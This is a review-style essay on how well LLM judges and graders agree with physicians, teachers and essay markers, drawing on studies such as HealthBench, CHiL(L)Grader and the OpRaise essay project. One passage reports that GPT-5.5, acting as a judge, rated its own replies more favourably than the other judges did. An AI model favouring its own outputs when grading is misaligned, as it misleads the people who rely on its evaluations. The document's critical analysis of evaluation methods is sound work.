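| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Medical knowledge itself is uncertain | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Information is missing or the wording is ambiguous | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Unexpectedly, physicians did not disagree more when the medical evidence itself was uncertain. Perhaps they agree easily that a reply should acknowledge the uncertainty. When a user leaves out a detail such as an age, a dose or a pregnancy, however, each physician has to imagine it, and they may imagine different patients.

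This result matters more than the paper suggests. The paper plays it down because the classification explains only 3.4 percent of the variation in disagreement. But the disagreement rate across these 8,526 cases was about 19 percent, and if supplying the missing details lowered the third group's rate to 13.2 percent, the overall rate would fall to about 13 percent, a drop of nearly a third. This estimate assumes that the missing details cause the disagreement. Incomplete questions may also attract different criteria, such as those on seeking context, which divide physicians anyway.

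If a clinic could predict which cases physicians will disagree on, it could send only those to a second reviewer. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict disagreement from features such as the length of the reply and the wording of the criterion. Given one disputed and one undisputed case, their best model using these features identified the disputed one 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A model that used the meaning of the whole text did no better than guessing.

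### A second test in Japan

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to the Japanese health system, with 1,022 criteria. Two physicians independently graded one LLM reply to each conversation. They gave the same verdict on 75.6 percent of 911 criteria, with a kappa of 0.51.

This is a useful check because the physicians, the language and many of the criteria were new, although the conversations came from the same source. The agreement rate is close to the original 77.5 percent. Kappa is higher than the roughly 0.38 estimated above because the Japanese physicians' verdicts were split more evenly between met and not met, so chance could account for less of their agreement. In both countries, about one verdict in four seems to depend on which physician gives it.

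Hisada and colleagues resolved the disagreements in a review led by physicians on their team and compared nine configurations of LLM graders with the final labels. The best, the open model Qwen3.8-27B without extended reasoning, reached a macro-F1 of 0.851, and the weakest reached 0.795. Two physicians compared with each other reached 0.756. The researchers conclude that every grader agreed with the final labels more closely than individual physicians agreed with each other.

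The published comparison favours the graders, because they had to match the final label, while each physician had to match another physician who might have been wrong. On a yes/no question, if two physicians disagree, one of them must match whatever the review decides. If the review changed only the disputed labels, the average physician matched the final label on the 75.6 percent of criteria where the two physicians agreed and on half of the other 24.4 percent, or about 88 percent in total. The best grader probably matched it about 85 percent of the time. This second comparison favours the physicians, because their own verdicts went into the final labels. A fair test would need a new physician whose grades were not used to set those labels.

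The adaptation also uncovered faults in the criteria. More than a third of the problems the team corrected during quality control came from the original HealthBench. One criterion deducted eight points for desirable first aid. In another conversation, two criteria contradicted each other, apparently because different physicians had written them. A reply that told the user to stop a drug gained seven points under one and lost ten under the other, so its score would be meaningless even if a grader applied both perfectly.

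Other criteria were correct only in certain countries. For a conversation from Brazil about chest pain, a translated criterion required the reply to give Brazilian emergency numbers. None of 54 replies from 18 LLMs met it. After the team changed the number to 119, which is correct in Japan, 48 did. The overall score of one reply that had told the user to call 119 rose from 0.51 to 0.84.

GPT-5.5 drafted most of these adaptations, and specialists rewrote only 4.4 percent of the criteria from scratch. The LLM was good at replacing drug names, guidelines and institutions, but its drafts mostly added conditions. Physicians deleted redundant criteria, split overloaded ones and changed the points to reflect clinical importance. The LLM had been instructed not to change points or delete or split criteria, so the study doesn't show whether it could have done this work. The pattern still resembles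 what Szymanski and colleagues found with dietitians, whose criteria were more selective than the models'.

### Correcting a judge when physicians disagree

When physicians' labels conflict, a change to the judge prompt that brings the verdicts closer to one physician's may take them further from another's.

In a hypothetical case, a user asks a clinic's chatbot how much ibuprofen is safe for a headache. The reply gives the maximum daily dose and then asks whether the user has kidney disease. The criterion is "Asks about relevant conditions before giving a dose." The LLM judge passes the reply. One physician fails it because the question comes after the dose, and another passes it because a user would read both before taking anything. Whoever maintains the judge prompt can't tell from these two labels whether the judge made a mistake.

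The quickest way to settle a disagreement between two physicians is to add a third and take the majority vote. In HealthBench, this would add about 6,600 grades, roughly 11 percent, to those the physicians gave. A majority vote works well when one of the physicians was careless or missed a sentence. When the profession itself is divided on a question, the third vote depends mostly on which physician casts it, and a judge revised to match such votes would be fitted to chance.

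The choice of reference can greatly change how good a judge appears. The judge mentioned earlier from the review by Li and colleagues matched at least one expert on 83 percent of items but the majority of experts on only 51 percent. Matching at least one expert is easy, because if two physicians split on a yes/no question, any verdict matches one of them. In HealthBench, a judge that tossed a coin would match at least one physician on all of the disputed 22.5 percent and half of the rest, or about 61 percent. Auditors who report that a judge "agreed with an expert" need to specify which expert, and how they determined agreement when there were several.

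In adjudication, the physicians discuss the case or a more senior colleague decides. This takes more work than a vote, but it produces a reason for the decision, which the maintainer needs. In the ibuprofen case, the physicians might discover that they disagree about the word "before" and reword the criterion so that a question in the same reply counts. The judge's original verdict would then be correct, and the judge would not need to change. Adjudication can also reveal that one criterion contradicts another, as the Japanese review did.

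Its weakness is that the final label can look more certain than it is, because the most senior or persuasive person may have won. Senior reviewers can also overturn a reference that seemed settled. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) had panels of two specialists diagnose 300 patients from the records of a large public hospital in Johannesburg. The two most senior panels then reviewed the 20 cases where LLMs and the first panels disagreed most. The researchers report that this review found evidence that the LLMs' combined diagnoses outperformed the first panels'. An audit that treated the first panels as correct would have counted some of the LLMs' better diagnoses as errors. But 20 cases chosen for extreme disagreement are weak evidence about the other 280, and the senior panels saw both diagnoses before deciding, so a well-written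 LLM answer could have influenced them.

A clinic can also keep the conflicting labels and record, for example, that two of three physicians passed a reply. Borgohain and Mariathas favour preserving disagreement because auditors can't use a single "correct" label to tell whether a judge made a mistake or sided with a minority of physicians. With the conflicting labels, auditors could report the judge's errors separately for agreed and disputed cases. The judge clearly needs correcting if it fails replies that all the physicians passed, but may not if it takes one side of a dispute. The conflicting labels also suit Kim's method for estimating a pass rate, since a reply that half the physicians would pass can count as half a pass.

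The drawback of recording the disagreement is that a judge in daily use still has to pass or fail the reply, and the record doesn't determine which. The clinic might decide that one physician's objection is enough to fail a reply for a dangerous error, and accept that more replies will be failed wrongly. It might follow the majority on matters of tone.

It is probably best to keep every original label and adjudicate the disputes that would change the prompt. Adjudication is needed because neither counting votes nor raising macro-F1 can show why the physicians disagreed. If they lacked information, the clinic should provide it to them and to the judge. If they read a criterion differently, someone should reword it. If they accept different levels of risk, the clinic has to choose a level and write it into the rubric, but physicians who disagree with that choice haven't made an error.

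Even with settled labels, a rubric may require more than physicians do in practice. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a Chinese test of 2,500 cases with 30 yes/no criteria each. Physicians answered 285 of the cases, and other physicians who graded the answers found that they met only 34 percent of the criteria. This suggests that a rubric can describe a more exhaustive answer than a doctor would normally give, and that a judge that follows it closely will reward length. The score doesn't mean that two thirds of what the physicians should have said was missing, because most of the physician pool were still in training and busy people write short answers.

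Zheng and colleagues also trained a small judge on 52,209 of the physicians' verdicts, but they used GPT-5.1 as the judge for the main results, partly because it had not been trained on labels from the test it was scoring. A judge trained on one group's labels may reproduce that group's habits, including ones other physicians would dispute.

### LLM judges elsewhere in health care

HealthBench covers only one kind of task, and agreement between LLM judges and experts varies widely across health care. Li and colleagues reviewed 134 studies and compared agreement in 13 of them. In those 13, LLM judges agreed with experts 66 to 96 percent of the time, with a median of 83 percent. The 13 studies used different tasks, judges and reference labels, so the median is not an estimate of how well a new judge would do.

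How often LLM judges agree with experts depends partly on the task. Judges that checked individual statements about a hospital stay against the patient's record agreed with experts 89 percent of the time, across 13,290 statements, while judges that rated counselling replies agreed 73 percent of the time. This roughly fits the evidence on physicians, since checking a fact against a record takes less interpretation than rating the quality of a conversation.

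A model can also agree closely with human annotators on ordinary material yet miss errors. The review describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 checked whether medical concepts were valid. Its kappa with human annotators was 0.78 on the original concepts but only 0.24 after researchers altered them. Hospitals mostly want a judge to catch faults like those in the altered concepts, so an audit should include items with known faults even if such faults are rare in practice.

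The evidence on clinical summaries is particularly mixed. Croxford and colleagues (2025) had LLM judges score summaries of several clinical documents with PDSQI-9, a tool for rating the quality of medical documentation, and fine-tuned judges for this task. Li and colleagues report in their review that the judges agreed strongly with human evaluators. In another study they reviewed, however, judges of summaries did poorly at detecting invented facts, repetition and incoherence. On some measures, their scores tracked the experts' less closely than did those of BERTScore, an older program that only measures how similar two texts are.

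The studies differ in too many ways to say why one judge succeeded and others failed. Li and colleagues think a rubric written for the specific type of document helps, which is plausible but untested, because nobody has compared rubrics with the task and model held fixed. For the discharge summaries discussed earlier, the worrying finding is the one about invented facts, because a physician may notice awkward or repetitive writing at a glance but would have to open the patient's record to discover a false diagnosis.

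### Lenient judges and strict clinicians

An LLM judge may disagree with physicians about as often as they disagree with each other and still err mostly in one direction. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* tested this on the kind of question physicians disagree about most. Its author, the physician Koyar Afrasyab, deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations. A good reply would notice that something was missing, ask about it or express uncertainty. Four LLM judges and two independent clinicians then assessed a sample of 50 replies.

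The stricter clinician considered 52 percent of the replies appropriate. Every LLM judge accepted significantly more, from 66 percent (Grok 4.3) to 84 percent (GPT-5.5). The other clinician accepted 70 percent. Compared with that clinician, only GPT-5.5 was clearly too lenient, and Grok was slightly stricter. Whether LLM judges are lenient therefore depends partly on which clinician sets the standard. Still, no judge was stricter than both clinicians, and a clinic that wanted a cautious chatbot would have reason to prefer the stricter standard.

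The deletions were crude, leaving 24 of the 33 different shortened messages used for the sample broken off in the middle of a word. These breaks might explain the judges' leniency. On the 38 replies to broken-off messages, the judges accepted 27 percentage points more than the human consensus did, compared with only 4 points more on the other 12. The human raters may have been stricter because the break made it obvious that something was missing, so the judges might look less lenient on messages that are incomplete but read normally. Seven of the 33 messages were requests to rewrite a text or do similar office work, where medical uncertainty hardly matters, but they don't explain the leniency because the gap on those replies was only about 3 points. On the 28 replies to clinical questions that really lacked information, the gap was 29 points, compared with 21 in the whole sample. Afrasyab,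 who was also one of the human raters, decided which items belonged in this group, so an independent team should repeat the check.

### Panels of LLM judges

A panel, or jury, of several LLMs is meant to offset the faults of a single judge, and panels seem to help most for comparing models. When GPT-5.5 was the only judge in Afrasyab's test, it rated 14 percent of its own replies as overconfident, the second-best result of the four models. The other three judges put the figure at 30 percent, close to the worst. GPT-5.5 was lenient with every model, which explains some of the difference. After adjusting for this, its own replies still had an advantage of about ten percentage points, although with 50 conversations this could have been due to chance. The full panel's ranking of the four models stayed the same whichever judge Afrasyab left out.

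The panel was less useful for deciding whether a particular reply is safe, and the results depended heavily on the voting rule. The table shows some of the rules that Afrasyab compared on the 50 replies. A wrong pass is a reply that passed under the rule but that the stricter clinician did not accept.

| Rule for passing a reply | Kappa with stricter clinician | Wrong passes | Kappa with more lenient clinician |
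|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 passes it | 0.26 | 17 | 0.40 |
| Grok 4.3 passes it | 0.55 | 9 | 0.45 |
| At least two of four judges pass it | 0.30 | 16 | 0.35 |
| At least three pass it | 0.39 | 12 | 0.33 |
| All four pass it | 0.56 | 8 | 0.38 |

A two-out-of-four vote was hardly better than using GPT-5.5 alone, because judges that share a lenient tendency outvote the one that votes to fail. Requiring all four to agree halved the wrong passes, in line with the veto that Jain and colleagues tried on programming feedback, but Grok alone did about as well at a quarter of the cost. The sample is too small to rank these rules reliably. With the stricter clinician, the confidence interval for the unanimous rule runs from 0.27 to 0.79.

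The stricter clinician rejected eight of the 31 replies that all four LLM judges accepted. If the clinic sent a physician only the replies on which the judges disagreed, these eight would reach patients without review.

Borgohain and Mariathas cite a more favourable result for panels from MedHELM, a broad test of LLMs on medical tasks. A panel of LLMs agreed with clinicians slightly better than clinicians agreed with each other (intraclass correlations of 0.47 and 0.43). They attribute the difference to the panel's greater consistency rather than better judgment. This seems right, because combining several scores cancels out some of their random errors. Combining several clinicians' scores would do the same, so the fair comparison for a panel of LLMs is a panel of clinicians.

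The Johannesburg study's design allows a fair comparison between LLM and human graders. Its jury of three LLMs, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, compared each LLM diagnosis with an expert panel's and scored it from 1 to 5 for accuracy, the list of alternative diagnoses, the reasoning and the patient's safety. The expert panels had scored some of the LLMs' diagnoses in the same way. For 30 of these, a second expert panel repeated the scoring. Like the jury, it saw the first panel's diagnosis and reasoning and the LLM's output, but not the patient's record. Researchers can therefore test whether the jury's scores or the second panel's are closer to the first panel's.

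Bassett and colleagues describe the jury as stable and reliable in all their tests, but the design could make it look better than it is. The researchers adjusted the jury's scores to fit the expert panels' scores, which corrects any general leniency. A second human panel without the same adjustment would look worse by comparison. The researchers also report the raw scores, which are fairer to compare. Thirty diagnoses is a small sample, and someone who scores a diagnosis without the record can only check whether it resembles the reference. If the first panel got a diagnosis wrong, a jury that matched the panel perfectly would have repeated the mistake.

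The jury also scored the diagnoses that hospital doctors had made during the patients' stay, and gave all ten LLMs higher average scores for diagnosis and safety than the doctors. The researchers left reasoning out of this comparison because ward notes often lacked a list of alternatives or a written explanation. But the three companies whose models made up the jury had also made most of the models it scored. A jury of LLMs may recognise a good diagnosis more easily when another LLM has written it, and ruling this out requires comparing the jury's scores with physicians' scores of the same ward diagnoses. The study includes a small check of this kind, since the expert panels scored 30 ward diagnoses.

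## Teachers reviewing grades given by LLMs

If teachers reread every answer an LLM grades, the school saves little time, so it has to choose which answers they review. Confidence routing bases this choice on the LLM's own confidence. In audits that Gao and colleagues simulated, it did about as well as random selection at estimating an average. Routing may still help schools, which need each pupil's grade to be right.

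*CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) tests teacher review of LLM grades on short exam answers. The system keeps high-confidence grades, sends the other answers to a teacher and trains on the teacher's grades. The design is fairly careful, so its problems probably affect simpler systems too.

### How CHiL(L)Grader works

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, on answers that teachers had already graded. Prompting alone was not good enough. On answers from a data-mining course, the best prompt with five worked examples gave another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.60 with the teachers' grades. The fine-tuned Qwen reached 0.67. The researchers rejected a fine-tuned Llama that reached 0.68 because its grades were nearly two points too high on average.

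For each new answer, the model assigns a probability to every possible grade. It proposes the most probable grade, and that grade's probability is the model's confidence. For example, if a grade of 3 out of 5 has a probability of 0.4 and every other grade has a lower one, the model proposes a 3 with 40 percent confidence.

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the grades it proposes with 80 percent confidence, about 80 percent should equal the teacher's. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). The analyst sorts the grades into groups with similar confidence, finds the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of correct grades, and averages the gaps. With *n*ᵦ of the *n* grades in group *b*,

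ECE = sum over all groups of (*n*ᵦ/*n*) × |share correct − average confidence|.

Suppose a model proposes 100 grades. For 60 of them, its average confidence is 0.90 and 45 (75 percent) are correct. For the other 40, its average confidence is 0.50 and 22 (55 percent) are correct. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, or 11 percentage points.

Raikote and colleagues reduce this error by temperature scaling. With *z* for the logarithm of the probability that the model originally gave a grade, the adjusted probability of grade *g* is

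*P*(*g*) = exp(*z*₉/*T*) / sum over all grades *h* of exp(*z*ₕ/*T*),

where *z*₉ belongs to grade *g*. A temperature *T* above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 moves them apart. If a model gives two possible grades probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a temperature of 2 changes these to 0.75 and 0.25. The more probable grade stays the same, so the adjustment improves the confidence without correcting a single grade.

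The researchers pick the temperature that gives the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) on graded answers they have set aside. For the data-mining course, a temperature of 0.34 cut the ECE from 0.270 to 0.094. A temperature below 1 means the model had been underconfident on this course, although the paper presents overconfidence as the main problem. The best temperature for a collection of engineering answers was 1.82, so a school can't reuse a temperature chosen for a different course.

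The system then makes each proposed grade final if its confidence is at or above a threshold, and otherwise has a teacher grade the answer. Coverage is the share of answers that the system grades without a teacher. A higher threshold lowers coverage and usually makes the final grades assigned by the system more accurate.

The teacher's grades become new training data. Training on these alone can make the model forget what it learned earlier (catastrophic forgetting), so the researchers mix in old graded answers to similar questions, a technique called replay. When they left out replay in a trial with Llama 3.1 8B, weighted kappa fell from 0.863 to 0.025. After retraining, they recalibrate the model and move on to the next batch. Unlike revising a judge's prompt, this process changes the model's weights.

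### Kept grades and routed answers

The researchers tested the system on three datasets. DAMI contains 4,031 answers from the data-mining course, on questions worth 5, 8 or 10 points. SciEntsBank contains 10,804 science answers by primary-school children, graded from 0 to 4, and the test used only questions that were new to the model. EngSAF contains 5,798 engineering answers graded from 0 to 2. The researchers used the grades already in the datasets in place of corrections from teachers, so no teacher took part.

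| Dataset and batch | Coverage | Weighted kappa, kept grades | Weighted kappa, routed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAMI, first | 97.7% | 0.721 | not reported |
| DAMI, second | 35.1% | 0.882 | 0.535 |
| SciEntsBank, first | 70.1% | 0.436 | 0.000 |
| SciEntsBank, second | 36.1% | 0.764 | 0.253 |
| SciEntsBank, third | 43.2% | 0.410 | 0.327 |
| SciEntsBank, fourth | 47.5% | 0.715 | 0.501 |
| EngSAF, fourth, threshold 0.5 | 90.3% | 0.672 | 0.085 |
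| EngSAF, fourth, threshold 0.8 | 44.6% | 0.840 | 0.420 |

The last column shows how good the model's own grades would have been for the answers it sent to the teacher. The grades it kept were better in every batch, so its confidence is some indication of how good its grades are. In the third SciEntsBank batch, though, the difference was small and both values were poor.

The paper's abstract claims expert-level quality, which it defines as a weighted kappa of at least 0.80, on 35 to 65 percent of answers across the three datasets. In the results, kappa reaches 0.80 only in the second DAMI batch and, with the stricter threshold, in the last EngSAF batch. It stays below 0.80 in every SciEntsBank batch.

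Even the best result, on the second DAMI batch, is less impressive than its high weighted kappa makes it sound. The system kept its grades for 46 of the 131 answers. Going by the error rates in the paper's appendix, 21 of these grades matched the teacher's, 20 were one point off and five were off by two or more. Weighted kappa is high because it hardly penalises a one-point error on a ten-point scale. The threshold for this course was only 0.4, so the system finalised grades that by its own estimate were more likely wrong than right. A second teacher might also have been a point off on many answers, but the study didn't include one.

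Of the 85 answers the system did not keep, Raikote and colleagues count 81 percent as correctly routed, because the model's grade differed from the teacher's. By the same standard, the system was wrong to keep 25 of the other 46.

The model also shows little sign of having learned much from the corrections. The first DAMI batch had 130 answers, and with a coverage of 97.7 percent, the system finalised 127 grades and sent only three to the teacher. Three corrections and some replayed answers are unlikely to have taught the model to grade data mining. On questions it had seen in training, weighted kappa for all answers, kept and routed, rose only from 0.705 to 0.719, and exact matches fell from 37 to 27 out of 89. On new questions, weighted kappa rose from 0.365 to 0.474. The kept grades probably improved mostly because the system kept fewer of them and sent more to the teacher. Students in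 the first batch would not have had that protection, because the system finalised nearly all their grades.

### Errors made with confidence

When the model is confident in a wrong grade, no teacher reviews the answer and the grade becomes final. Because no teacher corrects the error, retraining can't fix the pattern that caused it. Suppose the model has learned to give full marks, with high confidence, to any answer that mentions overfitting. Students who use the word without understanding it will get full marks, and the teacher will receive other answers to review instead.

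The recalibration step has a similar gap. It uses the answers whose grades the system kept, and it requires the correct grades for them. The datasets supplied those grades in the study, but in a real exam no teacher would have graded these answers. Raikote and colleagues write that using the system with real instructors requires no changes, but a teacher would have to grade at least some of the kept answers.

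A school should still check a random sample of the kept grades. If 11 percent of them are off by two points or more, as in the second DAMI batch, a sample of 40 would contain about four such grades. That would be enough to show a teacher that there is a problem, but the sample would not identify every affected student.

A teacher using an ordinary chatbot can't easily copy this design, because many providers don't disclose the probabilities it needs. The teacher could instead ask the chatbot how sure it is, but when Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) asked three commercial models for their confidence in each mark, they found the answers uninformative and left them out of the analysis in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*.

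### Disagreement on proofs and exams

CHiL(L)Grader handles short answers, but grades for longer work also depend on conventions that the rubric may not mention. *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied this in a university course on economics and computing, using 30 submissions to one hard five-part proof question in which each part built on the earlier ones. A graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate assistant and an LLM (OpenAI's o3-mini) graded every submission with the same rubric. The table shows how often the graders chose the same rubric level for solution quality.

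| Part | Graduate and undergraduate assistants | Graduate assistant and LLM |
|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 100% |
| B | 100% | 73% |
| C | 73% | 63% |
| D | 70% | 67% |
| E | 93% | 33% |

On parts C and D, the LLM agreed with the graduate assistants almost as often as the undergraduates did. The gap was much larger on part E, where the two assistants nearly always agreed but the LLM matched the graduate on only ten of the 30 submissions. An audit of part A alone would have found no errors in the LLM's grading.

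The LLM often identified real mistakes but penalised them more heavily than the assistants did. It also took off marks when students skipped steps that the course allowed them to skip, or when a proof took a different route from the instructor's solution. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) likewise reports that anchoring to supplied reference material was the clearest fault it tested. The instructor's solution helps the LLM recognise a correct proof, but it can also lead the LLM to mark a different correct proof as wrong.

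O3-mini is an old model, and 30 submissions from one course is a small sample. But Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, found a related problem with newer models on the discrete mathematics exams of about 28 students. Their first prompt asked for complete justifications and made the models too harsh, so they wrote a second one that gave more credit for partly correct ideas. This lowered the average error of all six model configurations. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the error in the exam total fell from 12.7 to 8.0 points. But the correlation between the model's totals and the human graders' also fell, from 0.58 to 0.34, which means the model had become worse at telling stronger students from weaker ones.

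LLMs can grade well when answers are short and the criteria are explicit. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Assess Short Text Responses*, Rubin and Grissom (2026) had LLMs score what future school principals wrote and said about hiring teachers. The written answers averaged 49 words. The stronger models, given detailed rubrics with examples, agreed closely with trained human scorers.

### Degree essays at three universities

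OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a May 2026 report from a Cambridge-led project, compared LLM marks with official marks on 761 psychology essays by 125 students at Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan universities. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each marked every essay out of 100. British universities group these marks into bands: a First (70 and above), an upper second (60 to 69), a lower second (50 to 59), a third (40 to 49) and a fail.

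In the project's technical paper, Corsi and colleagues report that they tried 27 prompts per model on 153 essays and tested the best prompts on the other 608. These results are for a weighted average of the three models.

| University | Same band as the markers | Average difference in marks | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 63% | 5.2 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 53% | 5.2 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 8.3 | 0.36 |

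The percentages look even worse when compared with giving every essay the same grade. If marks at each university roughly follow a bell curve, giving every essay an upper second would match the official band about 52 percent of the time at Nottingham and 34 percent at Manchester Metropolitan, and the models did hardly any better. At Cambridge, giving every essay a First would match about 43 percent of the time, and the models clearly did better than that. The rank correlations show that the models could tell better essays from worse ones to some extent at all three universities, but not well enough to place them in the right band.

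Human markers also disagree with each other. Corsi and colleagues cite older studies in which two markers' marks correlated at between 0.47 and 0.93. The correlation for Cambridge falls within that range, the one for Nottingham is near the bottom of it, and the one for Manchester Metropolitan is below it. However, each essay in the project had only one official mark, so nobody knows how closely a second marker would have agreed with it.

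The University of Cambridge's announcement of the findings, *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, suggests that accuracy varied because Cambridge had the narrowest range of grades and Manchester Metropolitan the widest. That can't be the whole explanation, because marks in the sample varied less at Nottingham (standard deviation 6.8) than at Cambridge (8.6). The type of work may also have affected accuracy, since all the Cambridge essays were exam answers, all those from Manchester Metropolitan were coursework, and Nottingham's were a mixture. Because accuracy varied between universities, a university can't rely on another university's audit.

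All three models pulled marks towards the middle. On average, they scored an essay with an official mark of 75 several points lower and one with a 50 several points higher. Some prompts included instructions to avoid this, but the bias remained. Combining the models didn't remove it either, because they shared it. The models' marks agreed far more closely with each other than with the human markers' marks.

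The models also gave higher marks to longer essays and to essays with a wider vocabulary and more complex sentences. These effects were small, but the same features were almost unrelated to the human marks.

### Why grade boundaries matter

The effect of an average error of five marks out of 100 depends on whether the errors move essays across a grade boundary. A drop from 72 to 67 turns a First into an upper second, but a drop from 67 to 62 does not change the essay's class.

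A model that pulls marks towards the middle makes its largest errors at the top and bottom. Suppose it moves every mark 40 percent of the way towards 60. Marks between 50 and 70 change by at most four, and since most essays lie in that range, the average error is small. But a 75 becomes a 69 and loses its First. To get a First from the model, an essay needs a 77 from a human marker. An essay that a human marker failed with 35 passes with 45.

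These errors don't cancel out over a degree. A human marker who is sometimes five marks too generous and sometimes five too strict will do limited harm to a student's final average, but a student whose work consistently deserves 73 would get about 68 from this model on every essay and graduate with an upper second instead of a First. Rescaling the model's marks to widen their spread would restore the number of Firsts, but many would go to the wrong students if the model had ranked the essays badly.

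Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* describes a separate study in which overall marks were fairly close to human marks on average, but marks for individual criteria differed considerably. A student marked this way would get a plausible overall mark but misleading advice on what to improve.

Teachers choosing a confidence threshold need to know how many of the grades accepted without review fall on the wrong side of a grade boundary. A school could also send every answer graded near a pass mark to a teacher, however confident the model is. This would miss answers that the model graded far from their correct band, so teachers would still have to check a random sample of the rest.

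### Feedback that changes with the student's description

Teachers can compare an LLM's mark with an official mark, but written feedback has no such standard, and its faults may not be visible in any single case. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) gave four LLMs 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders and asked for comments to help each student revise. They then repeated the request for the same essays with one added sentence about the student, such as "The student is Black / African American" or a statement that the student was unmotivated.

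The comments focused on spelling, verbs and capital letters when the prompt described the student as an English language learner, and more on evidence and argument when it didn't. Students described as high-achieving got suggestions for developing their ideas, while those described as low-achieving got short corrections. Students described as Black, Hispanic or Asian got more praise and less criticism of their arguments than students described as white, along with remarks about culture or family. Comments for girls more often used words such as "love" and "empathy".

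To measure these shifts, Tan and colleagues listed the 20 words most typical of the feedback for each description. For English language learners, the list included "spelling", "verb" and "tense". The description raised the share of these words in the feedback from 4.9 to about 8.7 percent, excluding very common words and words from the essay topics. The researchers chose the lists from the same feedback in which they then counted the words, so the measured effects are probably somewhat inflated. They tested older models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 3) and examined comments rather than grades.

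A teacher who reads one essay at a time would have almost no chance of noticing the shift. A reminder to capitalise "I" is correct if the student wrote "i", and it even looks well chosen if the teacher knows that the student is still learning English. The problem is the missing comment about weak evidence, which the same essay would have received if the student had been described differently. The teacher never sees that other feedback, and comparing different students doesn't solve this because their essays differ too.

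Auditors can find the bias by giving the LLM the same essays with different descriptions and comparing the feedback. The researchers' word lists became fairly stable only at about 300 essays per description, so a teacher with a class of 30 can't do the check alone, but a school district or the company that sells the tool could.

Teachers can avoid the strongest effects by leaving out the student's background. *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students’ Writing* (Sparks, 2026) describes a Texas teacher who tells her writing tool only about skills and goals, for example that a student usually writes one to three sentences and should aim for four or five. But tools connected to a school's records may receive the background automatically. When Tan and colleagues gave the models only a name, such as Lakisha or Juan, some of the same patterns appeared, though they were weaker and less consistent.

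Keeping information about one student's work from affecting another student's grade is simpler. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026) reports that earlier grading in the same session can bias later grades, and recommends grading each submission in a separate session.

### The students' objection

Some students object to machine marking for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. OpRaise held focus groups with 14 staff and 11 students, who described an unwritten "social contract" in which students put effort into their work and somebody who knows the subject reads it. Some students said they would feel "cheated" if an AI marked it. One from Manchester Metropolitan worried that a student who had worked hard would feel that the essay "hasn't been received by anyone of importance".

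Eleven volunteers are too few to show how common this view is, and "many students" in the University of Cambridge announcement seems an overstatement. Some participants also hoped that AI would make marking less subjective. But better models would not remove the objection, because participants already found it hard to tell human feedback from AI feedback of the same length and still cared which it was.

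Confidence routing is hard to reconcile with this view, because no human reads the work of students whose grades the system keeps. That may not matter for a weekly quiz. In *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025), a classroom pilot, some students benefited from fast, low-stakes feedback, though others found it overwhelming. Their teachers liked the AI's comments more than its scores, and edited them when the two did not match. For a final-year essay, though, the students' complaint seems reasonable. Staff also have something to lose, because marking is one of the main ways lecturers find out what a class has misunderstood.

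### The model as a second reader

A university can avoid much of this by having a person mark every essay and using the LLM only to check the marks. If the two marks differ widely, a second person looks at the essay. OpRaise's advisory board was open to such uses as long as people kept the final decision. Human markers need checking too. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025) compares an instructor's grades with GPT's on 70 handwritten exams and treats disagreements as possible signs of inconsistent human grading.

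Many essays could need rechecking. If the differences in the project's sample roughly follow a bell curve centred on zero, a limit of ten marks would flag about one essay in eight at Cambridge and one in three at Manchester Metropolitan. The flagged essays would mostly be the best and worst, because the models give those marks closer to the middle. Markers who repeatedly had to defend their Firsts might start giving fewer of them.

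The university could reduce this problem by allowing for the model's usual bias. If the model typically gives 69 to essays that people mark 75, a marker who gives an essay 75 has reason to look again if the model gives it 58, but not if it gives it 69. Markers should also record their own mark before seeing the model's, since OpRaise warns that work pressure may lead them to defer to the model.

It may be better still for the LLM to report possible errors without proposing a mark. In the proof course, the two human assistants often disagreed because one of them had missed a mistake, while the LLM often found real mistakes but judged them too harshly. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest using LLMs to point out potential problems for a person to review. A teaching assistant can check whether a reported gap in a proof is real and decide how much it matters in that course. But this saves no marking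 time, so it offers little to a university that wants an LLM because it is short of staff.

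## Human rescoring of the Texas state reading test

The Texas Education Agency had a staffing problem when it redesigned the state's school test, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). The new version has six to seven times as many questions that require a written answer, and The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the agency hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023. Since December 2023, a computer program has scored most of the answers and people have scored about a quarter. School districts can also ask for a person to rescore an answer, which costs $50 unless the score changes.

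The program, which the agency calls an automated scoring engine, is not an LLM judge. It can only imitate the scores people gave to earlier answers to the same question. According to the San Antonio television station KSAT, officials distinguish it from generative AI such as ChatGPT because it does not learn from one answer to the next, but an LLM's weights don't change between answers either. Because the engine is not an LLM, the Texas case can't show how well an LLM would grade, but it does show how human review of machine scoring works when there are millions of scores and schools can challenge the results.

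### How people and the engine divide the work

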